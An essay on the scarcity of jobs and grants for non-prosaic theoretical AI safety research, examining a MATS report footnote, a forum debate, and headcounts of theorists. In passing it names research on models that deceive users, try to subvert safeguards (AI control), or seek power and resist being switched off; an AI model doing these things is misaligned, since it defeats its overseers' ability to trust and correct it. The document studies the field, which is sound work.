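# How thin the job and funding market for theoretical AI safety research is, and what evidence would settle it

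## The claim and the exchange that produced it

MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, published the view that there are "few opportunities for those pursuing non-prosaic, theoretical AI safety research" in a footnote to a report on hiring, *Talent Needs in Technical AI Safety*. Carson Jones, McKenna Fitzgerald, Ryan Kidd and a writer who uses the forum name yams signed the report, which appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong on 24 May 2024.

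AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Technical researchers in the field study the systems themselves rather than law and policy. Most of them experiment on the kinds of models that companies already build. For example, they look inside a language model for the parts that produce a behaviour, or test whether a model will deceive its users. A smaller group works mainly with proofs, definitions and arguments, such as those about how any agent that pursues goals must reason and decide.

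The term "prosaic" comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who used it in 2016 for advanced AI that people build by extending existing methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about the nature of intelligence. Prosaic safety research assumes AI will be built this way and studies today's methods. Non-prosaic research is not mainly about today's machine-learning systems. The MATS claim covers only work that is both non-prosaic and theoretical.

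MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a training programme that pairs people early in their careers, whom it calls scholars, with established researchers. In 2024 its research phase lasted ten weeks. Kidd, who managed and edited the report, is co-executive director of MATS, according to *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. MATS had a reason to ask employers what they wanted, because a training programme does well when its graduates find work, and it had the contacts to get an answer.

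### The interviews of early 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams and colleagues held 31 interviews of 30 to 120 minutes with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, social scientists, strategists, funders and policy experts. Everyone spoke on condition of anonymity. The writers published a synthesis, which they describe as a distilled consensus. It ties no opinion to a person or an organisation, so readers cannot tell how many of the 31 held a given view or how many did theoretical work. Kidd later said that the series had not excluded advocates of theoretical or non-prosaic approaches, but gave no number.

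The study was prompted by an often-repeated claim that AI safety's greatest shortage is of people who can lead research, not by questions about the market for theory. Its writers found the claim partly right, mainly for mid-sized organisations that wanted more leadership capacity. Even at those organisations, soft skills often mattered more than deep insight into the problem.

They sorted what the interviewees asked for into three types of worker. A Connector originates research ideas and links experimental work with theoretical understanding; their examples are Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner. An Iterator, of whom Ethan Perez is the central example, runs experiments quickly and learns from each result what to try next. An Amplifier knows enough to be useful in the research but contributes most by managing people and projects. The writers warn that few people fit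 only one type and that experienced researchers are hard to place in any of them.

They then ranked the types by demand in four kinds of organisation. Sizes are in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee. "Scaling labs" are the companies that build the largest models.

| Kind of organisation | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at scaling labs (e.g. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI) | Iterators | Amplifiers |
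| Small technical organisations (under 10 FTE) | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Growing technical organisations (10 to 30 FTE) | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The reasons differ by row. Safety teams at the scaling labs had a long backlog of experiments and wanted experienced people to run them. Small organisations were short of money, and their founders could usually manage the staff themselves. As an organisation approached about 20 FTE, it began to need Amplifiers badly. The writers also talked to academics, though universities are not in the table. Academics too wanted Iterators most, but they rated Connectors more highly than the labs or the small organisations did, and they prized research that ties current models to older ideas about artificial intelligence. The writers left out governance organisations because they doubted they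 had enough data.

Demand for Connectors was low almost everywhere else. Most small organisations exist because one Connector had an idea and hired people to pursue it, so that role is already filled. Few organisations of any size showed interest, although most would make an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of influential ideas. One interviewee, asked whether another "big ideas" person would help, answered that the ideas would have to be really good. Replying to a reader's comment, yams and colleagues said many interviewees had named these proportions: fifty more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. Connectors would then fill roughly one in sixty to one in thirty of the new posts.

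The table includes Connectors only under independent research, and the ranking there rests on an inference. Funders told the interviewers that they had plenty of talented applicants. They wanted more proposals in a few directions that already looked promising, such as those in the public calls of the foundation Open Philanthropy or the agendas of MATS mentors, and were less interested in "a profusion of speculative new agendas". MATS inferred that funders would also prefer independent researchers to work like Iterators. This is plausible, but the funders' comments apply about as well to a theorist who joins an established theoretical agenda as to an experimenter.

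Low demand for Connectors does not by itself establish the claim about theory either. The writers describe most Connectors as people who can design and run experiments and who use theory to choose which ones are worth running, not as pure theorists. Prosaic employers could hire all four of the named examples. If organisations hesitate over candidates like these, they will presumably hesitate more over someone who does no experiments. But the interviews, as published, do not measure demand for pure theorists, and the writers do not count posts or grants for theoretical work in the main text.

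### How the claim entered the footnote

The report did not originally include the sentence about few opportunities. The original footnote only defined terms. It limited technical AI safety to research mainly about the current technological paradigm, and added that this left room for theory but favoured theory with a strong experimental foundation.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher who favours theory, objected in the comments. He pointed out that theoretical mathematics is about as technical as work can be, whether or not it involves experiments. He thought the omission of careful philosophy was more important, though it was harder to argue that philosophy counts as "technical". He said that if MATS meant research within today's paradigm, it should call it "prosaic" or "on-paradigm". He added that newcomers should know what they were choosing: on-paradigm work is easier to make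 progress on and has more money and people than theory, but in his view its researchers are like the drunkard who looks for his keys under the streetlamp because he can see there.

Kidd conceded the point about definitions and rewrote the footnote so that technical safety research covered current and future paradigms, in contrast to governance, policy and ethics. He also added the sentence at issue, writing that because prosaic safety dominates the current job and funding market, "we believe there are few opportunities" for people who pursue non-prosaic research. He asked readers who disagreed to write in, and said that MATS would love to hear of more jobs or funding for non-prosaic work.

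So the claim began as a correction to a definition. MATS gives one reason for it, that prosaic work dominates the field, but this supports the claim less than it may seem to. An overwhelmingly prosaic field can still have an opening for every competent theorist if there are few theorists. MATS's other evidence was the general knowledge of people who place researchers for a living, and "we believe" fairly describes that kind of evidence.

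Kidd's later comments were firmer and broader. He called the scarcity a "fact about the world" and wrote that gifted newcomers to non-prosaic theory have few opportunities for mentorship as well as for jobs and funding. He also listed theoretical or non-prosaic work that MATS had supported: Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, research on cooperative AI by Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, Vivek Hebbar's empirical work on agent foundations (the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they reason), and John Wentworth's selection theorems. Supervised training places are opportunities too, so the list is weak evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that there are almost no opportunities, but it is consistent with there being few.

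### Two meanings of "talent needs"

The new footnote did not end the argument, because Benson-Tilsen thought it contradicted the title. The footnote described the report as mainly about the job and funding market, while the title referred to the talent needs of technical AI safety. Benson-Tilsen took "talent needs" literally, to mean the skills and knowledge that somebody must have to solve the problem. Kidd meant the jobs and grants for which organisations are seeking people. A survey of employers could check talent needs in Kidd's descriptive sense, but it would settle them in Benson-Tilsen's normative sense only if employers know what the problem requires.

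Kidd blamed a miscommunication. He wrote that MATS was generally describing the opportunities that existed, and that working out which ones should exist was beyond the report's scope. Benson-Tilsen accepted that he had not known the idiom, and proposed "Hiring needs in on-paradigm technical AI safety" as a clearer title. Kidd declined, partly because he found it unwieldy and partly because it would work against the new sentence in the footnote. Another commenter called the existing title actively misleading if the report was about jobs and grants. Kidd first replied that the opening sentence already mentioned the needs of safety teams, but he later changed the title. The report is now called *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), and MATS's site dates it to 26 May.

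The two men hardly differed on the facts. Benson-Tilsen's first comment had already described theory as the poorer and emptier part of the field, and he never produced a list of overlooked jobs. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Benson-Tilsen said his picture of funding assumed that MATS's paragraph about funders was representative of the whole landscape, with a few smallish exceptions, and that this assumption could be false. To that extent he was relying on the same 31 interviews, so his agreement does not confirm them.

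They disagreed about what a newcomer, or MATS, should do about the shortage. Kidd thought it counted against sending gifted newcomers into theory, because there were few jobs and mentors for them and a Connector needs a long time to produce anything influential. He suggested that people who disliked this should found organisations, support mentees, publish concrete agendas or petition funders. Benson-Tilsen thought the main way anyone can directly help align very capable AI is through ideas outside the current paradigm, so strong newcomers should get every encouragement to look for such ideas, and the shortage itself should be fixed. He also suspected that the shortage perpetuates itself, since people rarely prepare for work that nobody seems to pay for.

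The underlying disagreement is about how far to trust the people who already work in the field. Benson-Tilsen anticipated the reply that researchers make mistakes but are still at the forefront, so their combined guess about what newcomers should do is the best available. He argued that this follows only if those researchers know how to turn effort into progress. He recalled that a couple of years earlier, nearly all experts would have agreed that their own plans for alignment would not work and that the field had no settled paradigm. He was not sure that they would have said so openly, or that they would still say so. If they would, their hiring plans reflect what they intend to try next and give little guidance about what work would help solve the problem.

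MATS did not keep strictly to the descriptive reading either. yams and colleagues state that they aim to influence new researchers' careers, and their first conclusion is that MATS should weight its intake towards Iterators. In the comments they went further and called job openings and grant-makers' preferences a decent proxy for the gaps between the present pool of researchers and an ideal one, which is a claim about what the field ought to contain. Benson-Tilsen had misread the title, but MATS did reason from what employers want to what the field needs, as he had objected.

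The exchange also covered what might fill the gap. Kidd, the co-director of MATS, wrote that MATS wished to go on supporting novel ideas but was not Refine, Conjecture's incubator for new directions in alignment research. Conjecture planned no further cohort of Refine after the first. According to its *what i learned running refine*, aiming fully at the target would have taken more effort, and MATS, then called SERI MATS, was already doing well at expanding conceptual alignment research. Conjecture had thus stopped partly because it trusted MATS to cover some of the ground, but Kidd was now explaining that MATS had a different purpose. He did offer to consider paying for a revival of Refine from the budget he distributed through the funding platform Manifund.

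He offered to consider exploratory doctorates too, arguing that a PhD already gives a young researcher several years of funding and considerable freedom. Benson-Tilsen doubted the freedom, because supervisors have an incentive to favour publications that an existing academic community will welcome. He knew at least a little about roughly a dozen professors on one list of potential safety supervisors, and guessed that one and a half of them would happily support a student who was really exploring. He said he could be wrong and asked for more data. The two could therefore agree that funded doctorates exist but disagree about whether they are an opportunity for this kind of research.

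### What employers can and cannot report

Readers raised several objections to the interview method. One, whom MATS addresses as Jamie, commented on the Effective Altruism Forum copy that asking current organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A company with a hundred vacancies has at most one for a chief executive, but that doesn't show how many people the economy needs to start companies. yams and colleagues replied that they had deliberately said little about the talent needed to found organisations, because that depends on the field's wider strategy, which is complicated.

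The reply concedes most of the point. The writers themselves describe a Connector as usually heading a small organisation built on that person's ideas. Such a position never appears as a vacancy because it exists only once someone funds it, so even careful interviews with existing employers will miss it. They will also miss a theorist who lives on a personal grant. The objection applies less to the funders' testimony, since a founder also needs money, and that testimony too pointed towards established directions. The evidence about grants is therefore the part of the MATS evidence most relevant to theorists, but the report gives it one paragraph and no figures.

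A LessWrong commenter who sided with Benson-Tilsen raised a second objection. The commenter imagined a field with 10,000 researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and 10 in agent foundations. Interpretability would then have nearly all the jobs, money and concrete ideas for further work, and nearly all researchers would probably call it the most promising direction. An interviewer would hear the same answers whether or not agent foundations mattered more. Kidd replied that he could not speak for MATS alone, that the organisation was reviewing its priorities, and that he would respond on those later. In the meantime, he had added some requests for proposals to his Manifund profile.

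The thought experiment is a sound argument against inferring priorities from vacancies. It does not refute the claim about scarcity, because theoretical jobs are scarce in the imagined field. It does expose a difficulty with counting them. A random sample of 31 people from those 10,010 would have about a 3 per cent chance of including even one agent-foundations researcher. MATS did not sample at random, and the real field is less lopsided. Still, interviews mostly with people who speak for prosaic employers can establish that those employers do not want theorists, but are a poor way to find the few places that do.

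In a third comment, a member of Anthropic's interpretability group wrote that management was the most important role the group was then trying to fill, and that research engineers mattered more than the report implied. MATS replied that the two accounts agree, because one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a team can put management first and still need Iterators in greater numbers. This is fair, but it means that the rankings do not separate how urgently an organisation needs a type from how many of that type it would hire. The difference is large for Connectors. yams and colleagues held that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would achieve more together than thirty Iterators. An organisation can value each Connector highly and still have few posts for them, and a theorist looking for work will mainly notice how few posts there are.

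yams and colleagues also wrote that their priorities held only for the moment, because interviewees' predictions about future needs were mixed. They asked readers not to conclude that the field would never need more Connectors. MATS Research conducted 23 more interviews on the subject in late 2025. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the posts and documents that its author could find in late April 2026, still reports many gaps and, in many cases, only outdated or unreliable sources.

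## What counts as non-prosaic theory, and what "thin" means

In the MATS claim, "prosaic" describes the object of study, while "theoretical" describes the method, which is proof, definition and argument rather than experiment. Prosaic research can badly need theory. Christiano thought in 2016 that the main proposals for aligning prosaic AI were so far from working code that researchers needed better ideas before they would know which experiments to run.

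The two distinctions together give four kinds of research. Most of the examples below come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual catalogue of the field's research programmes.

| Object of study | By experiment | By proof, definition and argument |
|---|---|---|
| Today's machine-learning systems | AI control: testing whether safeguards hold when a model tries to subvert them | Debate theory: proving when honest argument wins before a weaker judge |
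| Something else | Empirical agent foundations, such as Vivek Hebbar's project at MATS | Tiling agents: finding out when an agent can modify itself and keep its goals |

Hebbar's project is one example of experiments on something other than today's systems, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) looks like another. It compares standard learning agents with agents built on an unusual theory of uncertainty. People who talk about the market often drop either "theoretical" or "non-prosaic". Kidd's list of projects that MATS had supported, for example, covered theoretical *or* non-prosaic work, which includes three of the four cells, while the footnote covers only one.

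### Where the boundary runs

It is better to judge whether research is prosaic by what its definitions and theorems are about than by what the researcher hopes to apply them to. *Work with me on agent foundations*, a call for a paid collaborator by the independent researcher Alex Altair, describes research that is purely mathematical and involves no machine learning as such. Altair adds that the theorems should apply to machine-learning systems. If that hope made the research prosaic, nearly all safety theory would be prosaic too. A workable test for classifying the method is what would refute the result. A result is theoretical if a gap in the reasoning would refute it, and experimental if a different measurement would.

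Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda passes both tests fairly easily. Its goal, according to Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. In a recent example, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), Kosoy and Pathak study a learner that repeatedly picks one of many options, sees an outcome and collects a reward. Much of learning theory assumes that a correct description of the environment is among the learner's hypotheses. This assumption fails when the environment contains other agents as capable as the learner, as we should expect in a world with many AIs.

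Kosoy and Pathak therefore use hypotheses that describe the world only in part. For each option, a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and in every round an adversary picks one from the set. Let V* be the highest expected reward per round that a player who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee against the adversary. The learner's regret after T rounds is then

R(T) = T × V* − (expected total reward).

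If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to V* or exceeds it. Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case with linear rewards and constraints. Its regret is roughly √T, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them unless P = NP.

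This agenda uses proofs to study abstract learners. In the funding application *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy suggests that one strand of it may also explain why today's deep learning systems generalise as they do. That would be a welcome by-product, but the main subject is still agents in general.

John Wentworth's programme on natural abstractions studies which concepts different minds would form, and when one mind could translate its concepts into another's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider agents that make the same predictions but have different internal models. They prove which conditions are necessary, and which are sufficient, to guarantee that a hidden variable in one model can be translated into the other. They are interested in more than today's systems, and also point to babies, who learn a new word from a handful of examples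 and so must already have most of the concept.

This programme is harder to place than Kosoy's because its central hypothesis is empirical. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan et al., 2023) distinguishes between the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions and a particular mathematical description of those abstractions. No theorem alone can establish that real minds converge. Wentworth also plans to work on real systems eventually. In *The Plan 2025 Update*, he proposes to resolve the confusions about agency and abstraction, then look through an AI's internal concepts for a good goal and redirect the system towards it. The present work is non-prosaic theory, while the last stage would be prosaic and largely experimental, so Wentworth could move between cells of the table without changing job or purpose.

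The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses mathematical methods, but it applies them to neural networks, which are a prosaic object. As Arb Research describe ARC's work on what it calls heuristic explanations, its researchers want a formal account of what it is to explain a network's behaviour, and an automatic way to find such explanations. They could then predict which unfamiliar inputs would cause extreme behaviour. Their current target is a method that predicts properties of a network's outputs by reasoning about the network, and that is certifiably at least as accurate as running it on a sample of inputs. The advantage over sampling is clearest for rare failures. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1 per cent chance of showing it.

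Complexity theory applied to AI debate belongs in the same cell, though less obviously. In a debate, two AI systems argue before a judge weaker than either, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Theorists ask what such a judge can reliably learn from powerful but untrusted players. *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that protocols such as prover-estimator debate come with a proof that some property, such as honesty, holds in all but a small fraction ε of cases. But where a proof concerns an equilibrium of the game, the guarantee holds only if training brings the models close enough to that equilibrium. The players in the theorems are idealised, but they stand for models that would be trained with today's methods.

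A paper's cell depends on what its theorems are about, not on which branch of mathematics it uses. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) also uses complexity theory, but it is non-prosaic because it analyses agreement between people and AI agents in general. It contrasts this with the large literature on the specifics of current systems, such as how to stop users from talking a language model out of its safeguards.

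Singular learning theory relates what a model learns to the shape of its loss landscape, meaning how its error changes as its parameters vary. One of the theory's main quantities, the local learning coefficient, roughly measures the complexity of the solution the model has found. AISI ask whether researchers could track it during training to predict abrupt changes in a model's capability or honesty. The programme includes both proofs about the coefficient, which count as theory, and measurements of it in trained networks, which count as experiment, so each project has to be classified separately. A commenter on *The Plan 2025 Update* objects that the basic theory describes an idealised learner that weighs every possible setting of the parameters, whereas real networks learn by small local steps. Wentworth still thinks something like singular learning theory is probably a necessary foundation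 for natural abstractions, which means non-prosaic work can depend on prosaic theory.

Steven Byrnes studies the human brain. According to Arb Research's summary, he hypothesizes that particular hardwired circuits implement part of our social and moral instincts, and that people who understood those circuits might adapt some of them for AI that uses a yet-to-be-invented variant of reinforcement learning. A strict reader could call this prosaic because reinforcement learning already exists, but both the brain and an uninvented algorithm lie outside today's systems. Whether the work is theory is harder to decide, because Byrnes argues from neuroscience and proves few theorems. This section counts argument as theory, not only mathematics, because the original complaint about the MATS footnote was partly that it left out careful philosophy.

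Mathematical theories of deep learning are the easiest of these cases to classify by object, because they are about today's systems. Principia, a London research group led by Andrew Saxe, builds simplified models of learning that can be analysed exactly, and uses them to explain how large networks form representations and generalise. The method is mostly mathematical, though Principia's fellows may also design experiments to check the theory's predictions. The connection to safety is looser than in debate theory, because a good account of why networks generalise would be useful even if nobody thought they were dangerous.

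### Narrow, middle and wide counts

These cases suggest three ways of counting, each of which contains the one before.

| Count | What it includes | Programmes it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Non-prosaic theory only | Learning-theoretic agenda, natural abstractions, Byrnes's brain-like AI |
| Middle | Also theory aimed at aligning machine-learning systems | Heuristic explanations, debate theory |
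| Wide | Also all other mathematically led safety work | Singular learning theory, mathematical theories of deep learning |

The middle and wide counts differ in what the theorist is trying to prove. The middle count covers work that tries to prove a safety property, such as honesty in a debate, or to develop a tool for checking one. The wide count adds general theories of learning, including projects that test the mathematics by experiment, and attempts to make AI systems produce outputs that provably meet a formal specification. A paper in singular learning theory that proved something about deception would belong in the middle count, but the programme as a whole is broader and belongs in the wide count.

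Existing categories do not match any of the three. The "Theory" heading in Arb Research's catalogue includes heuristic explanations, while Byrnes is under "Safety by construction" and singular learning theory is under interpretability. AISI's heading is broader still. It includes the question of why some batch sizes and learning rates work better than others, which only the wide count would include, and a problem from Kosoy's agenda, that of finding a prior over possible worlds with which an agent could plan in a feasible amount of time. Counting posts or grants by their headings will therefore get the narrow count wrong, so anyone making that count has to look at what each person would be doing.

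Taken literally, the MATS claim is about the narrow count. The other two are still relevant to job seekers because the skills overlap. Altair's research draws on probability, information theory and dynamical systems. Principia asks for a background in theoretical machine learning, physics or applied mathematics, and also mentions dynamical systems, so a mathematician might qualify for both. If most theorists would gladly take either, the wide count describes their prospects better than the narrow one. If they entered the field to work on agency and would leave rather than study learning rates, the wide count includes many places useless to them.

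### Four senses of "thin"

A market can be thin because there are few places, regardless of how many people want them. It can also be thin as a share of the field, which is the sense that fits the reason MATS gave, that prosaic work dominates. The number of theoretical posts can rise every year while their share falls, if the rest of the field grows faster.

Someone deciding whether to apply will care more about places per seeker. Labour economists call a version of this ratio market tightness:

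tightness = open places / people seeking them.

A tightness of 1 means one place for every seeker, and 0.1 means one place for every ten. The term is confusing at first because a *low* value means places are hard for applicants to get.

The remaining sense is quality, meaning how long a place lasts, whether the holder can renew it, and how freely the holder can choose the problem. Altair's fellowship shows why this needs separate treatment. It offered $25 an hour for 20 hours a week over three months, or about $6,500, with a decent chance of an extension. People on an earlier project had needed about six weeks to learn the background, and Altair wrote that results on such questions seem to take longer than three months. Without the extension, the place would probably end before the research produced anything. Principia's call, with applications due in February 2026, paid more, at $40,000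 to $50,000 for six months, with extension subject to funding and mutual interest. But its fellows join an agenda that Saxe leads. Neither place would meet Benson-Tilsen's more demanding standard. He asked whether a clever newcomer who wanted to think about alignment from scratch for three years could get one year's salary, with a review at the end of that year.

The four senses can give different answers about the same market. In the following example all the figures are invented.

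| Invented market for theorists | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open places for theorists | 10 | 20 |
| Open places in the whole field | 200 | 500 |
| Theorists' share of places | 5% | 4% |
| People seeking theoretical places | 40 | 160 |
| Tightness | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Length of each place | 12 months | 6 months |
| Research time paid for | 10 years | 10 years |

The number of places has doubled, so the market is less thin by that measure. But the number of seekers has quadrupled, so tightness has halved, with eight seekers per place instead of four. Theory's share has also fallen. Each place lasts half as long, so together the places fund the same amount of research as before.

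Contract length also distorts the count of places. Funding for one researcher for a year can pay for one twelve-month post or four three-month fellowships. The fellowships add four times as many openings to the year's total, although the amount of paid research is the same. A shift to shorter contracts can therefore make the market look busier while the places in it get worse.

The denominator of the ratio is even harder to determine. Suppose that in the invented market only 20 of the 40 seekers in year 1 could do the work, and only 25 of the 160 in year 2. Tightness for qualified people then rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the market becomes easier for them even though the average applicant's chances halve. Discouragement can also raise the ratio. If people see no future in theory and stop looking, two places with two applicants give a tightness of 1, which looks healthy. Benson-Tilsen suspects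 that people rarely prepare for work nobody seems to pay for, which is a reason to distrust a high ratio in a very small market.

### Why the same records can support opposite answers

Two people can accept the same complete list of openings and still disagree about whether the market is thin. A mathematician who would be happy with any safety problem that needs proofs sees the wide count growing. Someone who wants several years to look for new foundations counts only the narrow openings that allow that much freedom, and finds almost none.

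They may also disagree about who is a serious candidate. yams and colleagues noted that apparently many aspiring Connectors applied to MATS while few employers wanted them, and suspected that the field was attracting too many inexperienced ones. A later review comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says instead that the agenda has more problems ready for work than researchers, so competent researchers are the bottleneck. Both could be right, because many people may want to do theory while few meet the standard of a particular agenda. Having open problems also doesn't mean that an agenda has paid places for people to work on them.

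Kosoy's own group illustrates the difficulty. Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher for about a year, and the funding platform Manifund lists the request as not funded. The first risk named in the application is that the group might not find anyone suitable. The case could therefore be taken as evidence that money is scarce or that talent is. Strictly, there was no opportunity to count, because nobody could get the post, but a qualified theorist might reasonably say that only the salary was missing.

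Some of these disagreements would disappear if people said which count, which sense of "thin" and which period they meant. Others are about facts missing from a list of openings, such as how many applicants could do the work, or how often six-month contracts with a possible extension are extended.

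## How many people are employed and how many posts are advertised

Labour economists distinguish the stock of jobs (the posts people hold at a given time) from the flow (the posts that open over a period). The flow matters more to a theorist looking for work, but the stock is easier to count and shows roughly how many theorists employers have chosen to keep.

### Theorists among some 600 researchers

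The fullest public headcount comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

McAleese began with a spreadsheet of organisations known to do technical safety research. Each row gives a founding year, a closing year if the organisation has closed, one research category and a number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). He estimated the FTEs by checking the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and its published research, then making what he calls "an intuitive guess". The rows add up to 629 FTEs. Subtracting the 25 at three organisations that had closed by 2025 leaves the 604 active FTEs he gives in his text. The total printed under the table is 645, which would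 imply 620 active FTEs, but it is left over from an earlier version that listed Apart Research twice.

McAleese lists three active organisations under agent foundations: Alex Altair's Dovetail Research with 5 FTEs, Vanessa Kosoy's CORAL with 2, and Orthogonal with 1. These 8 FTEs are 1.3 per cent of the total. The narrow, middle and wide counts need a few more rows.

| Count | Rows in McAleese's list | FTEs | Share of 604 |
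|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Dovetail 5, CORAL 2, Orthogonal 1, Steven Byrnes 1 | 9 | 1.5% |
| Middle | Also the Alignment Research Center 4 | 13 | 2.2% |
| Wide | Also Timaeus 8, Simplex 2, ARIA 1 | 24 | 4.0% |

If only mathematics counts as theory, Byrnes is excluded, leaving 8 FTEs in the narrow count and 12, or 2.0 per cent, in the middle one. Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment, accounts for most of the difference between the middle and wide counts. Simplex is a small interpretability group with a theoretical approach, and ARIA is a British government agency that funds research on provably safe AI.

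Which groups belong in the wide count is a matter of judgement. A generous reader might add Vincent Conitzer's group on multi-agent alignment (8), the nonprofit LawZero (10), Max Tegmark's group (5) and two interdisciplinary organisations, PIBBSS and ACS (5 each). That would bring the wide count to 57 FTEs, or 9.4 per cent, although many of those people surely do experiments. For comparison, McAleese lists 31 FTEs at a single organisation, METR, which evaluates what AI models can do.

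These shares could be wrong in either direction. Each organisation has only one category, so theorists inside large organisations are not counted separately. McAleese lists all 50 FTEs at AISI under evaluations. In their catalogue for the same year, Arb Research estimate that 5 to 10 FTEs work on asymptotic guarantees, which means trying to prove that a safety procedure such as debate would work given enough data, training time and computing power. Most of the people they name in this area were at AISI. Moving those people out of evaluations would raise the middle count to between 18 and 23 FTEs, or 3.0 to 3.8 per cent.

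Independent researchers are also easy to leave out of a list of organisations. Byrnes has his own row, but John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on natural abstractions, do not.

Other errors make the whole field look too small, and so make theory's share look too large. McAleese tried to count only teams that work full-time on safety, and he accepts that he may have underestimated the number of researchers at the laboratories. He estimates that Google DeepMind has 30 FTEs, but one commenter thought its safety team had more than 40 people. Another commenter noticed that McAleese kept revising his estimates for past years upwards. In 2022 he had put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, but his new figure for that year was above 100. The commenter reasoned that if McAleese usually discovers people years after they start, his present figure may be too low by 50 to 100 per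 cent.

McAleese replied that he had added organisations, which supports the commenter's point, but also that the new model assumes every organisation has been its present size since the year it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in 2010. This assumption inflates the figures for past years but gives no information about 2025, so the commenter's correction is probably too large. Taken at face value, the correction would put the field at roughly 900 to 1,200 FTEs. If all the missing people did prosaic work, the narrow share would fall to between 0.7 and 1.0 per cent.

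The same assumption makes McAleese's fitted growth rate of 21 per cent a year for technical FTEs doubtful, because inflated early figures would tend to make it too low. Arb Research separately put the field's growth at around 20 per cent. At that pace, the narrow count would have to grow by about two FTEs a year to keep its share of the field.

### A second headcount, by agenda

Arb Research organise their catalogue by research agenda rather than by employer, so it includes independent researchers and theorists inside larger institutions. They spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information, but they also asked 50 technical researchers for a quick review. Most of their headcounts are wide ranges.

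| Agenda | Count | Estimated FTEs in 2025 | Funders that Arb Research name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Narrow | No estimate | None |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Narrow | 3 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, AISI, Coefficient Giving |
| Natural abstractions | Narrow | 1–10 | None |
| Tiling agents | Narrow | 1–10 | None |
| High-actuation spaces | Narrow | 1–10 | None |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Narrow | 1–10 | None |
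| Brain-like AGI safety | Narrow | 1–5 | Astera Institute |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Middle | 5–10 | AISI |
| Heuristic explanations | Middle | 1–10 | None |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Wide | 10–100 | Manifund, ARIA, Coefficient Giving and others |

Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy. Research on high-actuation spaces aims to infer an AI's goals with methods that would still work if future AI ran on quite different hardware. Behaviour alignment theory uses formal models to predict whether powerful systems will seek power or resist being switched off.

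The available estimates for the narrow agendas add up to between 8 and 48 FTEs. This sum counts some people more than once, because Arb Research list Wentworth and Lorell under two agendas and Abram Demski under both agent foundations and tiling agents. Counting each named person once is a better check, and gives 28 people across the seven narrow agendas. Some of them are surely part-time, and the lists are not meant to be complete.

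McAleese's rows give 9 full-time posts, while Arb Research's names suggest two or three dozen people. Both figures could be right if many of the researchers live on grants, hold university jobs or do this research alongside other work. The smaller figure is a better estimate of salaried posts at dedicated organisations, and the larger one of how many people had found some way to do the research. Even if all 28 worked full-time, they would be under 5 per cent of the field.

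The count for one agenda, learning-theoretic research, can be checked independently. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported that its American sister project had recently hired Alex Appel and Gergely Szűcs to work on it. With Kosoy, that makes three people, which matches Arb Research's count, so McAleese's figure of 2 FTEs for CORAL is probably one too low. An error of one person is trivial in a list of 604 but is more than a tenth of the narrow count.

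The size of the field as a whole depends even more on definitions. Arb Research estimate that more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" work on iterative alignment (adjusting the outputs of today's models until they behave better), most of them in the laboratories' post-training teams. McAleese's figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined is only 85 FTEs. Theory's share of the field could be 2 per cent or less than 1 per cent, depending largely on whether the post-training teams count as safety researchers. There are few posts for theorists under any of these definitions.

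### Why MIRI closed its programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, was the largest employer in the narrow count and is one of the three closed rows. McAleese gives it 10 FTEs in agent foundations until 2024, more than all the narrow rows still open combined.

*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), published in January 2024, describes how the organisation's priorities changed. MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. From 2017 it put most of its effort into more engineering-heavy research, and in December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the organisation, wrote that this push had largely failed. MIRI kept supporting agent foundations on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022 but did not try to expand the team. By 2024 its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction.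 They had also found the public and policymakers more willing to listen than they expected, so they put policy and communications first.

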